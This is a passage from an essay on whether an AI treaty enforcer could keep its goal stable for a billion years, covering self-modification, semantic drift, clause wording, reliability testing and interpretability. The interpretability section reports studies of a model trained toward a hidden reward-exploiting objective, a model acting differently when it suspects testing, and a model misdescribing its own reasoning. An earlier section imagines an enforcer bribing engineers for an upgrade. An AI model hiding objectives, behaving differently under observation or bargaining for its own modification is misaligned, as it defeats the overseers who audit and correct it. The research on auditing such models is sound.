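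The simplest theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it is built. In a fair world, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This assumption would fail for A and B if, say, B attacked every station that still ran the original code.

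Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result because the agent chooses its entire policy at once. A real agent has to work some things out as they arise, and it should be able to trust its future self without predicting every decision. They prove a second theorem for an agent that makes one choice at a time, but the proof requires that its choices never conflict. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, without remembering the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets $5 instead of $10, so it could have a good reason to modify itself.

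### Proofs for systems that learn

This may have little to do with how anyone would build an enforcer. Tomasik doubts that people could prove much about the learning systems that currently seem the most likely route to AGI, because much of what they do is hard to interpret. Like the AI researcher Mark Waser, he suspects a basic trade-off between how easily people can prove things about a system and how freely it can learn.

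Even without learning, A and B would need a formal definition of "weapon" to prove that a successor will uphold the clause, and if they had a good one, semantic drift would not be much of a threat. Proofs are more useful for narrower changes. An enforcer could prove that a faster program always gives the same output as the old one, and so improve its code without changing its judgement. No such proof exists for a new interpreter that understands star engines, because its output is supposed to differ.

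Recent work mostly replaces proof with a weaker standard. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) let a system adopt a change once there is enough statistical evidence that it improves the system's score on a chosen measure. They keep the search for changes separate from the tests that confirm them, and limit the risk over the whole series of changes. Their numerical, synthetic experiments show a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and running more tests.

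A limit on the whole series answers part of Yudkowsky's objection to testing. Suppose that A and B accept a total risk of 1% and allow change number n a share of it equal to

1% × 6 / (π² n²).

These shares add up to 1% however many changes there are. The billionth change is allowed a risk of only about 6 in 10²¹. If a change has to pass a series of independent tests without a single failure, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the required confidence, so the billionth change needs about nine times as many as the first. This works only if the tests really are independent and measure the right thing. An interpreter could improve its score on every test while its rulings on new machines got worse.

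*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no amount of work on the measure can close this gap completely. It describes self-improvement as a loop with a gate that should block bad changes and let the system make progress. If the possible changes are unlimited, no gate can guarantee both in every case. The reasoning is related to Rice's theorem. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. Both guarantees become possible if the list of proposals is finite and each evaluation has a fixed limit. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that the range of models a system can reach through its changes matters more than the fact that it changes.

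A and B could use this by approving, say, fifty interpreter designs when they sign and letting the enforcer switch only among those. They would know all the permitted designs in advance, but perhaps none of them could cope with conditions in the year one billion.

### What a strict ban costs

A strict ban on self-modification rejects every change, so it never lets a harmful one through. Its first drawback is that it makes design faults permanent. Suppose the enforcer stores the time since A and B signed the treaty as a 64-bit count of nanoseconds. After 584 years the count returns to zero, and the enforcer concludes that the treaty has just been signed. A strict ban would prevent anyone from correcting this fault, even if a programmer could do it in an afternoon.

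The original program will also eventually have nothing to run on if equipment lasts ten years and chip designs change. A and B could keep making the old chips for a billion years, or write an emulator, a program that makes a new machine behave like an old one. An emulator leaves the enforcer's own code unchanged, but each new emulator can introduce errors that the ban does not cover. A proof of identical output would be most valuable here.

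The greatest drawback of a ban on self-modification is that A and B can go on learning when the enforcer cannot. Suppose the enforcer begins a thousand times stronger than B, and B's strength grows by 1% per century. B catches up after about 70,000 years, less than a ten-thousandth of a billion years. The enforcer could build more ships of the old design for a while, but it might not recognise the weapon that defeats it.

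B need not have planned this when it signed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They give two reasons rivals might doubt such a promise: a large gain in power can make breaking it far more rewarding, and a country's intentions can change with its leaders. An enforcer is supposed to solve both problems, but one that can't modify itself only postpones them until B's technology surpasses it. A and B could prevent that by halting technological progress everywhere, which is a much larger restriction than a ban on changing one machine.

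A partial ban looks more practical. The enforcer could freely improve its telescopes, ships and factories, and could change its code whenever it could prove that the output stayed the same. Changes to the interpreter would need the agreement of both A and B, as well as a comparison with the original. This would make the interpreter the slowest part of the system to improve, even though it has to recognise new weapons.

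### Letting the goal change slowly

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejects fixed components for AI at or above the human level. He expects the changeable parts to find ways around the fixed ones. The system could also ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change the fixed parts. A frozen enforcer, for example, might offer A's engineers a favourable ruling in return for an upgrade.

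He proposes giving an AI metagoals, which are goals about how its goals should change. One kind aims for goal stability, so that the top-level goals eventually stay much the same. The other aims for "moderated goal evolution", in which the goals may keep changing, but only slowly. He also suggests combining the two, so that a system allows gradual change when it understands its situation well and returns to stability when it is too uncertain.

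The mathematics of the stable version relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process that turns one version of the goals into the next. If F shrinks the distance between any two sets of goals to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1, then repeating F makes the goals converge to a single set that F leaves unchanged. If the first revision moves the goals by one unit and c is 0.9, later revisions move them by at most 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and the total change cannot exceed ten units. With c at 0.999, the maximum is a thousand units.

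The theorem therefore guarantees that the goals converge, but not that they end up near where they began. F alone determines the end point, so any starting goals lead to the same one. A and B would get the treaty they signed only if F had that treaty as its end point, and designing such an F is about as hard as preventing drift. Goertzel says that his proofs are only sketches and that his approach is unlikely to give absolute guarantees.

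Moderated change is even less suitable for a treaty, because it limits only how fast a goal changes, and a slowly changing goal can still end up arbitrarily far from the original. The same problem arises if A and B compare each version only with the one before. Moderated change makes more sense for an AI whose makers hope it will outgrow their own moral views. A and B want an enforcer that keeps the goal they gave it, and if their views change, they can amend the clause themselves.

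### Competition and the dominant enforcer

Storing values in small, protected modules, as Hanson imagines, would ban changes to the goal and little else. It would not prevent the drift he expects from competition, the same process by which the lenient inspection stations came to outnumber the strict ones. In the passages Tomasik quotes, Hanson allows that people may one day coordinate well enough to stop this drift, though he doubts that anyone is close.

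There is a good reply for the case of A and B. Competition changes the mix of values when there are many competitors and none can stop the others from growing. A dominant enforcer has no equally strong rival, and it decides how many stations of each kind to build. It can therefore pass up an improvement that would make it 5% more efficient but might distort its goal. Tomasik notes that AIs in a more evenly matched world may be under pressure to improve themselves quickly, even if that makes their goals less reliable.

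But the reply assumes that the enforcer remains dominant, and a strict ban on self-modification undermines that assumption. If B grows while the enforcer does not improve, the competition that Hanson describes returns, and the enforcer must either quickly start improving itself or lose. A and B would also compete for influence over a dominant enforcer without challenging its strength, for instance by supplying the examples from which it learns what counts as freight. The enforcer's protected goal would stay the same in every copy, but the side with more ships at the border would have more influence over what the enforcer took "weapon" to mean.

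## Narrow mandates and limits on new situations

The side with more ships at the border can influence the meaning of "weapon" only because the enforcer has to interpret the word. A and B could leave less to interpretation by wording the clause more narrowly or by preventing unfamiliar cases.

### Three versions of the clause

Suppose A and B consider three rules for what one party may place in the other's half:

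- no weapons;
- none of the guns, missiles and warheads on an attached list;
- nothing that can deliver more than a billion joules to a target within a second (about the energy of a quarter of a tonne of TNT).

| Object | "No weapons" | List | Energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile with a large warhead | bans it | bans it | bans it |
| A's mining laser with the ten-metre mirror | depends on the interpreter | allows it | allows it |
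| Mirror that could burn a city | depends on the interpreter | allows it | bans it |
| Thousand-tonne freighter at 1% of light speed | depends on the interpreter | allows it | bans it |
| One gram of an engineered plague | bans it | allows it | allows it |

Only the general ban covers the plague, but it also leaves the most to the interpreter. Arms control in Earth orbit has the same difficulty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Space Weapons Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that systems built for purely civilian needs can also attack other objects. According to *Shared Risks* (2023), a report from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the intentions behind such technologies are often unclear. Azcarate Ortega (2022) borrows a distinction from the law of targeting between an object's use (its present function) and its purpose (its intended future use). Telescopes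 can show that A uses its laser to cut asteroids, but not whether A intends to turn it on B's ships in a century. If the interpreter gradually gives less weight to that possibility, the treaty changes in effect although its wording stays the same.

A list of banned weapons leaves less room for semantic drift, though the interpreter must still decide whether a new kind of launcher is a "gun". The list would forbid even an antique cannon in a museum, and B can evade it by inventing a weapon that isn't on it.

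The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how far a list of banned items can fall behind existing weapons. The Soviet Union developed the nerve agent Novichok years before the treaty took effect in 1997. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that member states added it only after the attempted assassination of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. This was the list's first update. Russia objected until the other members accepted its proposal to list further chemicals. A and B could expect similar bargaining whenever one of them had already built the device proposed for the list.

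Novichok counted as a chemical weapon even before the update, because the lists exist to guide verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW (2019), which oversees the treaty. The definition published by the OPCW covers every toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A and B could likewise keep the general ban and use a list to tell the enforcer what to inspect, but then the interpreter would again have to judge purposes. Even for chemicals, UNIDIR (2022) asks whether the new entries solved the deeper problems of compliance or only masked them for a while.

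*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that treaties for AI systems could be far longer than ordinary ones and include rules for technologies that do not exist yet. A and B could agree now on what happens if anyone learns to draw matter off a star. But the article warns that longer texts can contain more ambiguities and contradictions, and that stating constraints without their purpose encourages an AI to find loopholes.

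The energy limit works well for the mirrors. At the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, a mirror reaches the limit at about three-quarters of a square kilometre, and that threshold stays the same even after ten thousand rulings on smaller mirrors.

The limit is unworkable for freight, though. At 1% of the speed of light, anything heavier than about a fifth of a gram carries more than a billion joules. To comply, a thousand-tonne freighter would have to cross the other side's half at no more than about 160 kilometres an hour, and it would take nearly seven million years to travel one light year. A and B could exempt freighters, but a freighter that hit a city at 1% of light speed would release as much energy as a thousand megatons of TNT.

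The limit also permits A's laser, because its power is ten megawatts with either mirror. A and B could add a limit on intensity, say a million watts per square metre at 1,000 kilometres, which would ban the laser with the ten-metre mirror and allow it with the ten-centimetre one. A could then aim 47 of the permitted lasers at the same point, and together they would exceed the intensity limit. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar problem with teams of AI agents, in which each agent finds its own part lawful and blames the others for the illegal result.

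Even this clause leaves some room for interpretation. If B parks a thousand-tonne station beside one of A's stars, and another of A's stars moves past at ten kilometres a second, the station has no kinetic energy relative to the nearer star but 50,000 times the limit relative to the other, so the clause has to specify which star to measure against. It also has to define its units. The joule is defined using the kilogram, which until 2019 was the mass of a metal cylinder in France. Within a century, the cylinder and its official copies had drifted apart by about 50 micrograms. Constants of nature now define the kilogram, and A and B should define their joule in the same way.

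### Default rules for doubtful cases

Nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, so A and B also need to tell the enforcer what to do when it can't decide.

The enforcer could leave a device in place when it can't tell whether the device is a weapon, but B would then have a reason to make its weapons hard to identify, for instance by building guns into mining equipment. If the enforcer instead removed every doubtful device, A could obstruct B's trade by raising doubts about every cargo. And if the device were A's machine for pushing a comet away from B's capital, removing it would let the comet destroy the city.

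*AGI and Lock-in* proposes choosing an option that is "suboptimal but definitely non-catastrophic". For example, the enforcer might let A run its star engine at 1% of full power, far from anyone's home. This seems the most sensible default for a single case, but B can exploit it over a series of cases. If B keeps sending shipments of a hundred well-disguised guns, the enforcer might let in ten each time because ten guns can't destroy a city. After a hundred shipments, B would have a thousand guns in A's half. To prevent that, the enforcer must judge the combined effect of its compromises, and it still has to decide what counts as "catastrophic".

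Referring the case to A and B gives each a veto. If they don't agree, the enforcer needs another default, and the party it favours has no reason to agree. If B has grown much stronger, A may accept B's reading to avoid a quarrel, even though A joined the treaty so that B's growth would not matter.

A tribunal could decide for them. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that it might also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, which would give the enforcer precedents before a crisis. But the article acknowledges that a tribunal could itself drift from what the parties intended. It cites the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which came to play a large part in interpreting the organisation's rules although the treaty reserved that role for the member states. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear appeals. A or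 B could disable the tribunal in the same way.

Finally, the enforcer's power could lapse when it meets a case that it can't resolve. If one hard case comes up each year and the enforcer can't resolve one in a million of them, the treaty will probably end within a million years. B could also create such a case once it felt strong enough to win a war. A fixed end date would remove that opportunity, but A might prefer to fight earlier if it expected B to be stronger by then.

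### Keeping hard cases from arising

*AGI and Lock-in* also describes stronger measures for an institution that fears drift more than anything else. If an argument or piece of information keeps dividing its judges, or keeps convincing supervisors that a system has gone wrong, the institution can stop showing that material to its systems. Weak AI systems would learn to recognise the material and keep it away from the other systems. For example, if reports on A's star engine always divided the copies of the original interpreter, the enforcer could ban such engines near inhabited worlds and read no more about them.

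The filter reduces drift because information can't change a judge that never receives it. But it also creates blind spots. If the enforcer refused to study star engines, B could hide a gun inside one. The filter will also make mistakes, and if it wrongly blocks 1% of a million reports a year, the enforcer misses ten thousand reports it should have read. The filter also has to recognise the same argument in new words, so it has to do some interpreting itself.

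An extreme version would stop all philosophical inquiry that might change the institution's values. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that this could keep values stable even if they would prove incoherent on reflection. A and B's clause may have such a flaw, since they never settled whether a machine's abilities or its owner's intentions make it a weapon, but the flaw would not change the values of an enforcer that never examined the question. However, events can force the enforcer to consider such questions. If B's people move into computers, the enforcer must decide whether a program that deletes them is a weapon, which requires a view on whether deleting a copy of a person kills anyone.

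Stopping technological and social change would prevent most of these cases. If nobody invented anything, A and B could make a complete list of weapons, and the enforcer would need to learn very little. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't consider technological progress very likely to cause drift by itself, so a halt makes sense only for an institution determined to avoid every dilemma it hasn't already considered.

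The halt would be a far greater burden than the other measures. The enforcer would need enough surveillance to stop forbidden research in both halves, and A and B would give up every medicine and energy source they had not yet discovered. A civilisation that halted too early would never leave its planet, and on Earth complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years. A and B already have starships, so they could escape a dying star, but a halt would leave them exposed to anyone outside the treaty who kept inventing. The paper mentions Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

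A and B might get much the same result without banning research by waiting to finish their list until technological maturity, which MacAskill describes in the Forethought essay as the point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could. But the enforcer would first have to get through the whole period of discovery, when most of the new devices appear. Even then, engineers could combine known parts in ways nobody had tried.

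### Treaties that protect a wrong

These measures preserve bad terms as well as good ones. Suppose that when A and B sign, A keeps millions of computer-based minds as slaves, and B doesn't object. Two centuries later, B's people are horrified and send armed ships to free the slaves. The enforcer destroys the ships, which is correct under the treaty, because the clause forbids B's weapons in A's half. The better the enforcer resists drift, the longer it protects A's slavery from outside intervention.

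*Freeing Thucydides* concedes that a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties make it, and could lock in their bad goals. MacAskill adds that people may lose one source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because new generations replace old ones, and MacAskill thinks morality may advance the same way. If A designs each new generation to share the values of the last, perhaps nobody in A will ever question slavery.

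A narrow mandate is less dangerous in this respect than a broad one. The weapons clause doesn't stop A's citizens from freeing the slaves, or B's citizens from trying to persuade them to do so. *Freeing Thucydides* notes that the parties can leave cultural change open if they value a flexible future. *AGI and Lock-in* also argues that some stability may be needed to keep anyone from locking in bad values later. Without the treaty, A might conquer B and bring slavery there too.

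### Protecting a procedure for change

A and B could also have the enforcer protect a procedure for amending the treaty instead of a fixed set of terms. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The enforcer might then uphold "the treaty as amended by two-thirds of the people in each half". B's citizens could propose an exception for rescue missions, but two-thirds of A's people would also have to approve it, and it is unclear from the wording whether the slaves have a vote.

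The word "people" would now be as open to semantic drift as "weapon" was. Suppose A has a billion voters, all computer-based, and 100 million of them want to abolish the weapons clause. If copies count as people, this faction can reach a two-thirds majority by copying its members until it has 1.8 billion. If copies don't count, A can deny someone a vote by classing them as a copy. A wrong ruling on who may vote is more serious than a wrong ruling on a weapon, because it can change every term of the treaty rather than let through one kind of device.

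The procedure can also fail even if its terms stay the same. If A's government designs its citizens to approve of whatever it does, they can vote freely and still give the answer the government wants. A and B could add rules about how new citizens are created, but these would need interpretation too. They could instead accept any amendment that both sides have cryptographically signed. The enforcer could check the signatures without needing a definition of a person, but anyone who stole both keys could rewrite the treaty.

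A procedure has one advantage over fixed terms. As long as A and B have living citizens with a real vote, someone other than the enforcer can notice that the meaning of "weapon" has changed and vote to correct it.

How much a mistaken starting point matters also depends on where reflection leads. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy might eventually act in very similar ways, whatever values they began with. This might happen if some form of moral realism is true, roughly meaning that moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion. It might also happen through "Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds", the idea that agents who reason alike in a very large universe have grounds to act on a compromise among all their values, even if they never meet. In that case, only institutions that refused some philosophical investigations could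 keep widely different values, and the paper expresses the hope that few would refuse.

If the paper's suggestion is right, a procedure with enough room for reflection might eventually correct A's slavery. It might also end the weapons clause, because nobody knows whether the conduct that so many different institutions would come to share includes keeping A's and B's weapons apart.

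## What evidence could support a billion-year claim

A and B would arm the enforcer when they sign the treaty, long before anyone could see whether it keeps to the terms. By the survival formula, a 99% chance of lasting a billion years requires a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion per year. They therefore need evidence, before they sign, that a particular design is that reliable.

### What a failure-free test shows

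Suppose A and B run a thousand copies of the enforcer for a thousand years, or a million copy-years, and none fails. If the true failure rate were r per year, the chance of seeing no failures would be exp(−r × 1,000,000). This drops to 5% when r is about three in a million, so A and B could be 95% confident only that the rate is below that. They need a rate 300,000 times lower. To establish it in the same way, they would have to run 300 million copies for a thousand years without a failure.

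Butler and Finelli describe the same problem on a smaller scale in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a flight computer may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. The limit for the enforcer is nearly 90,000 times stricter.

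Fixing the faults found in testing helps less than one might hope, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the ones before it and so takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years.

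A clean record is also weak evidence about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, this observer gives each possible rate r a weight of exp(−r × t₀), the chance that it would have produced the clean record. Averaging over all the rates, the chance of surviving a further time t is

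t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so an enforcer that has run for a thousand years without failing has only an even chance of running for another thousand. The table shows the formula's results for longer records. A thousand independent copies running for a year count as a thousand years.

| Record without failure | Survives another million years | Survives another billion years |
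|---|---|---|
| a thousand years | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| a million years | 50% | 0.1% |
| a billion years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 99 billion years | 99.999% | 99% |

Someone who starts with a strong belief that the enforcer is reliable will end with a higher figure, but most of that confidence comes from the belief, not the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, to conclude after a thousand hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, an observer must have believed nearly as much before the test.

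These calculations assume that the failure rate never changes. None of the thousand copies is ever more than a thousand years old, so the test cannot reveal a failure that takes ten thousand years to develop. Similarly, a study that follows a thousand people from age twenty to thirty covers 10,000 person-years but provides no information about deaths at eighty. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changes with time, testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each age and test it in that state. Testers could not do this for an enforcer aged 500 million years, because nobody knows what state it would be in.

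New situations cause the same problem as age. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to an environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result for one environment into a result for another. A thousand years of clean rulings on guns and freighters would give A and B very little evidence about how the enforcer will handle a star engine. The thousand copies also count as a thousand tests only if their histories differ, because identical programs with the same history will make identical rulings.

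### Confidence that there is no fault

An enforcer with no faults would never fail, however long it ran. A and B could therefore look for evidence that their design is fault-free, instead of measuring a tiny failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine such evidence with test results. If P is the probability that a system has no faults, its chance of surviving any period is at least P. A clean test record raises this minimum, and they calculate by how much under worst-case assumptions about any faults.

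Suppose A and B are 90% sure that the enforcer has no faults, and it then completes a million years of testing without failure. By Strigini and Povyakalo's method, it has at least a 97% chance of surviving another million years. Its guaranteed minimum chance of surviving another billion years is 90.1%, so the test has added almost nothing to the initial 90%, and a billion-year claim has to rest on whatever made A and B 90% sure before the test.

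The developers' track record is one possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if a method has succeeded every time in n attempts, and an observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%. But A and B could not count one success with a billion-year enforcer until a billion years had passed. A shorter record of excellent work is some evidence, but a system that seemed faultless for a century may still have had faults.

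Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) limit such estimates to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", where perfect means never failing in a specific operating environment. A program that compares five copies of a bit might be simple enough, but an interpreter that has to understand ships, trade and the intentions of two civilisations is far too complex, and its environment will change.

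### Simulating the centuries

A and B could shorten the wait by testing the enforcer in a simulation that runs faster than real time. Butler and Finelli show that the benefit depends on how often a system receives a new input. If testers can check one input in a tenth of a second, reaching the aviation standard would still take more than a million years for a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second, but about sixteen months for a system that receives one a day.

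An interpreter that settles one hard case a year is slow in this sense. If A and B reset it to its original state every century, each century is a separate trial, and many computers can run trials at once. A 99% chance of lasting a billion years requires a failure rate of one in a billion per century, so A and B need about three billion simulated centuries without failure. At an hour per case, a million computers would finish in 34 years.

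Without resets, changes can build up over the whole billion years, so A and B would have to simulate about 300 complete histories. Each would take 114,000 years at an hour per case, because the cases in a history must run one after another. Resets therefore limit how far the enforcer can drift and also make it much easier to test.

The result is only as reliable as the simulated cases, however. Butler and Finelli note that testers also have to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. The 34-year test involves 300 billion rulings, and A and B cannot rely on the interpreter to check them. They also have to invent cases that resemble those of the distant future. They know enough about mirrors to simulate ten thousand of increasing strength, but they cannot simulate weapons based on undiscovered physics.

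Engineers often prepare for unknown future conditions by testing under harsher conditions than they expect. A bridge that holds twice its intended load will also hold the intended load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no quantity like weight that testers can increase, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under general strain. The interpreter could therefore pass a very difficult case and still get a simple one wrong.

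For semantic drift, simulation could find a pressure that changes how the interpreter reads "weapon", as the short trading experiments did for investment goals. It could also show that familiar pressures have no such effect over very long simulated periods. But it could not put a limit on drift caused by situations it leaves out.

### What a proof could cover

A proof that a program always does what its specification requires holds for a billion years as well as for a day. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which proofs yet did so. Researchers have since proved much more than seemed possible then. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia announced a proof that the C code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, matches its specification.

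Littlewood and Strigini describe two weaknesses of proofs. The first is that people and proof-checking programs can make mistakes, and learning that a proof is wrong doesn't show how often the system will fail. Better techniques can reduce this problem. The second is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. One cautious way to allow for this is to count the system as failing whenever the description is wrong. If A and B are 99% sure that the description is right and will stay right, they can claim a 99% chance of success for any period. But new hardware could make the description wrong, and equipment that lasts ten years would have to be replaced about a hundred million times in a billion years.

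Proofs would be most useful for the parts of the enforcer around the interpreter. A and B could prove that nothing writes to the stored original, that each reset restores it exactly, and that the program counts the votes of eleven judges correctly. If the clause had an energy limit, they could prove that the enforcer applies the limit to every object whose mass and speed it has measured. These proofs would rule out several ways the interpreter might change without permission.

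They would not show that its rulings match what A and B meant, because that would require the same formal definition of "weapon" as a proof about a successor.

### Reading the goal directly

Testing and simulation show what an enforcer does in the cases tested. Interpretability researchers hope to find out what it would do in other cases by studying its internal workings. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that this could let supervisors read an AI's thoughts directly. It adds that a dominant institution could use very slow methods, since it has no competitors to keep up with. A and B could spend a century studying one interpreter before giving it any power.

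In 2025, researchers could follow some of the reasoning inside a large language model, but far from all of it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. This mismatch is a strong reason not to rely on an AI's own account of its reasoning. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

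Another Anthropic study from the same year, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a goal they did not know about. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted a single objective in a fairly simple model, and the teams knew they were looking for something.

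Interpretability can also make simulations more trustworthy. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. Researchers suppressed internal signals connected with this suspicion, and the model then behaved worse in some of the tests. A and B would want to know whether their interpreter's good record depended on a similar suspicion.

This approach has an advantage over the others in detecting semantic drift, because it could reveal a change before it affects a ruling. Suppose the original interpreter checks what a mirror can do to a city, while the current one mainly checks whether the archive lists it as freight equipment. Their rulings may agree on every mirror that exists today, but someone who understood both systems could see that they would disagree about a stronger one. Before anyone builds a two-gigawatt machine, the same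 method might also reveal that an interpreter ignores everything above a gigawatt.

To rule out drift, though, investigators would have to understand nearly everything in the interpreter that can affect a ruling. If they can explain only a quarter of a model's behaviour, the rest could follow a different rule. They would also have to decide whether a difference from the original is drift or a sensible response to new facts. An interpreter that keeps learning would need to be re-examined periodically, and each examination could miss a fatal change.

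### Information that has lasted billions of years

No machine has run for long enough to serve as a precedent, but living things have preserved some information for more than three billion years. They do this by copying DNA, a molecule that stores information in a sequence of four chemical letters. The enzyme that copies DNA picks the wrong letter about once in 100,000 times. As Discover's *The Composer and the Cassowary* explains, the enzyme proofreads its work but still makes mistakes. Proofreading reduces the errors to about one in ten million letters. Other enzymes then search the new copy for mismatched letters, which leaves about one error in one to ten billion letters. A cell can therefore copy the three billion letters of a human genome with at most a few mistakes.

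Errors still accumulate over many generations, and natural selection has to remove them. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information selection can protect. Suppose the best version of a sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its competitors, and each letter has a chance u of changing when it is copied. A sequence of L letters comes through one copying unchanged with a probability of about exp(−u × L). It can hold its own against its mutants only if σ × exp(−u × L) is greater than 1, which means that

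L < ln(σ) / u.

With an advantage of σ = 10 and one error per 10,000 letters, the limit is about 23,000 letters. Most RNA viruses copy their genomes without proofreading, and those genomes are shorter than this limit. With the same advantage, reducing the error rate to one per billion letters would raise the limit to 2.3 billion letters.

Selection explains why some genes have hardly changed. Histone H4, a protein that DNA winds around, has 102 building blocks in both peas and cattle, and only two of them differ, although the ancestors of plants and animals separated more than a billion years ago. Accurate copying alone would not have kept the two versions this similar. In mammals, DNA with no useful function changes at about two letters per billion each year. At that rate, about 70% of its letters would differ from the original after a billion years, compared with 75% for two unrelated sequences.

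The genetic code is an even closer parallel to the enforcer's problem, because it determines how cells interpret the stored text. Cells read DNA in three-letter words, and each of the 64 words stands for a building block of protein or marks the protein's end. Almost all living things use the same code, but a few dozen variants exist. In the variant used by human mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, a word that usually means "stop" stands for a building block instead.

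So an interpreter can stay nearly the same for billions of years, but the genetic code has two advantages that the treaty lacks. First, its table has only 64 entries, so there are never new words to interpret, whereas the enforcer has to apply "weapon" to machines that did not exist when A and B signed. Second, a change in the code usually does immediate harm because it alters many proteins at once, but if the enforcer reads "weapon" too leniently, nothing may go wrong for thousands of years.

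Selection also preserved whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce, not what anyone had intended. Nothing outside the enforcer rewards faithfulness to the clause. If stations that misread it last as long and build as many successors as the others, σ is 1, ln(σ) is zero, and selection protects no information. It may even favour unfaithful stations, as when A and B gave more fuel to the lenient ones. A and B would have to select for faithfulness themselves by finding and replacing unfaithful stations, which works only while they can still identify them.

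### Why digital copies can do better

Eigen's limit applies to copies made from earlier copies without a reliable original to compare them with, but a digital enforcer can keep redundant copies and repair them. In a passage quoted by Remmelt, who criticizes this argument on the forum LessWrong, Shulman argues that comparing copies and using error-correcting codes can make harmful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in organisms. Finnveden's storage estimate supports this. If five copies fail independently and are repaired daily, each bit has about a 3 in 10³² chance per day of becoming wrong. That is more than 10²¹ times lower than the error rate per letter when DNA is copied.

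Shulman was writing about self-replicating space probes that spread for a very long time before carrying out their final instructions. A probe needs so much software and technical data that these instructions might add only a billionth to its storage, so protecting them would take few extra resources. A ten-word clause would also take few extra resources to protect.

Remmelt objects that a probe able to adapt to new worlds has to write new code, which it cannot check against old copies. He also argues that every method of keeping an AI aligned is a kind of error correction, because it compares what the AI does with some internal reference and corrects the difference. Such methods, he argues, cannot ensure safety in the long term. Shulman had already accepted part of this, writing that error-correcting codes keep the same programs available for eons, so they can be used to judge later changes,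 but that the codes do not cover every change that could come from learning.

Remmelt's first objection is right about comparing code bit by bit, but A and B can also compare rulings, and the original program can still evaluate a new version's behaviour in cases it can interpret. His broader conclusion does not follow just from calling all these methods error correction, because errors differ in how hard they are to correct. The difficulty here is that the stored original has no ready answer for a machine it has never encountered.

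### How confident the proponents are

*AGI and Lock-in* gives no separate figure for a billion years. It makes its most confident claim about stability over millions of years on Earth. For a trillion years, it still puts the probability above 50%, leaving aliens aside, and gives 20% as a more robust minimum.

These are probabilities that such stability is feasible, not that any particular institution would achieve it. The paper calls an institution very stable if an extremely well-informed observer, who had watched millions of similar civilisations, would give it a very high chance of lasting. A and B face both kinds of uncertainty. If there is a 60% chance that a reliable enforcer is possible, and theirs would then have a 99% chance of lasting, their overall chance is about 59%. More copies and better codes can improve only the 99% chance.

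Some parts of the case for an enforcer rest on calculation, but each calculation needs an assumption that people have to judge.

| Step | What A and B can calculate | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The clause survives in storage | how many copies they need at a given error rate | whether copies fail independently and repair never stops |
| The computer follows its program | how much redundancy each step needs | whether the hardware matches the assumed error rates |
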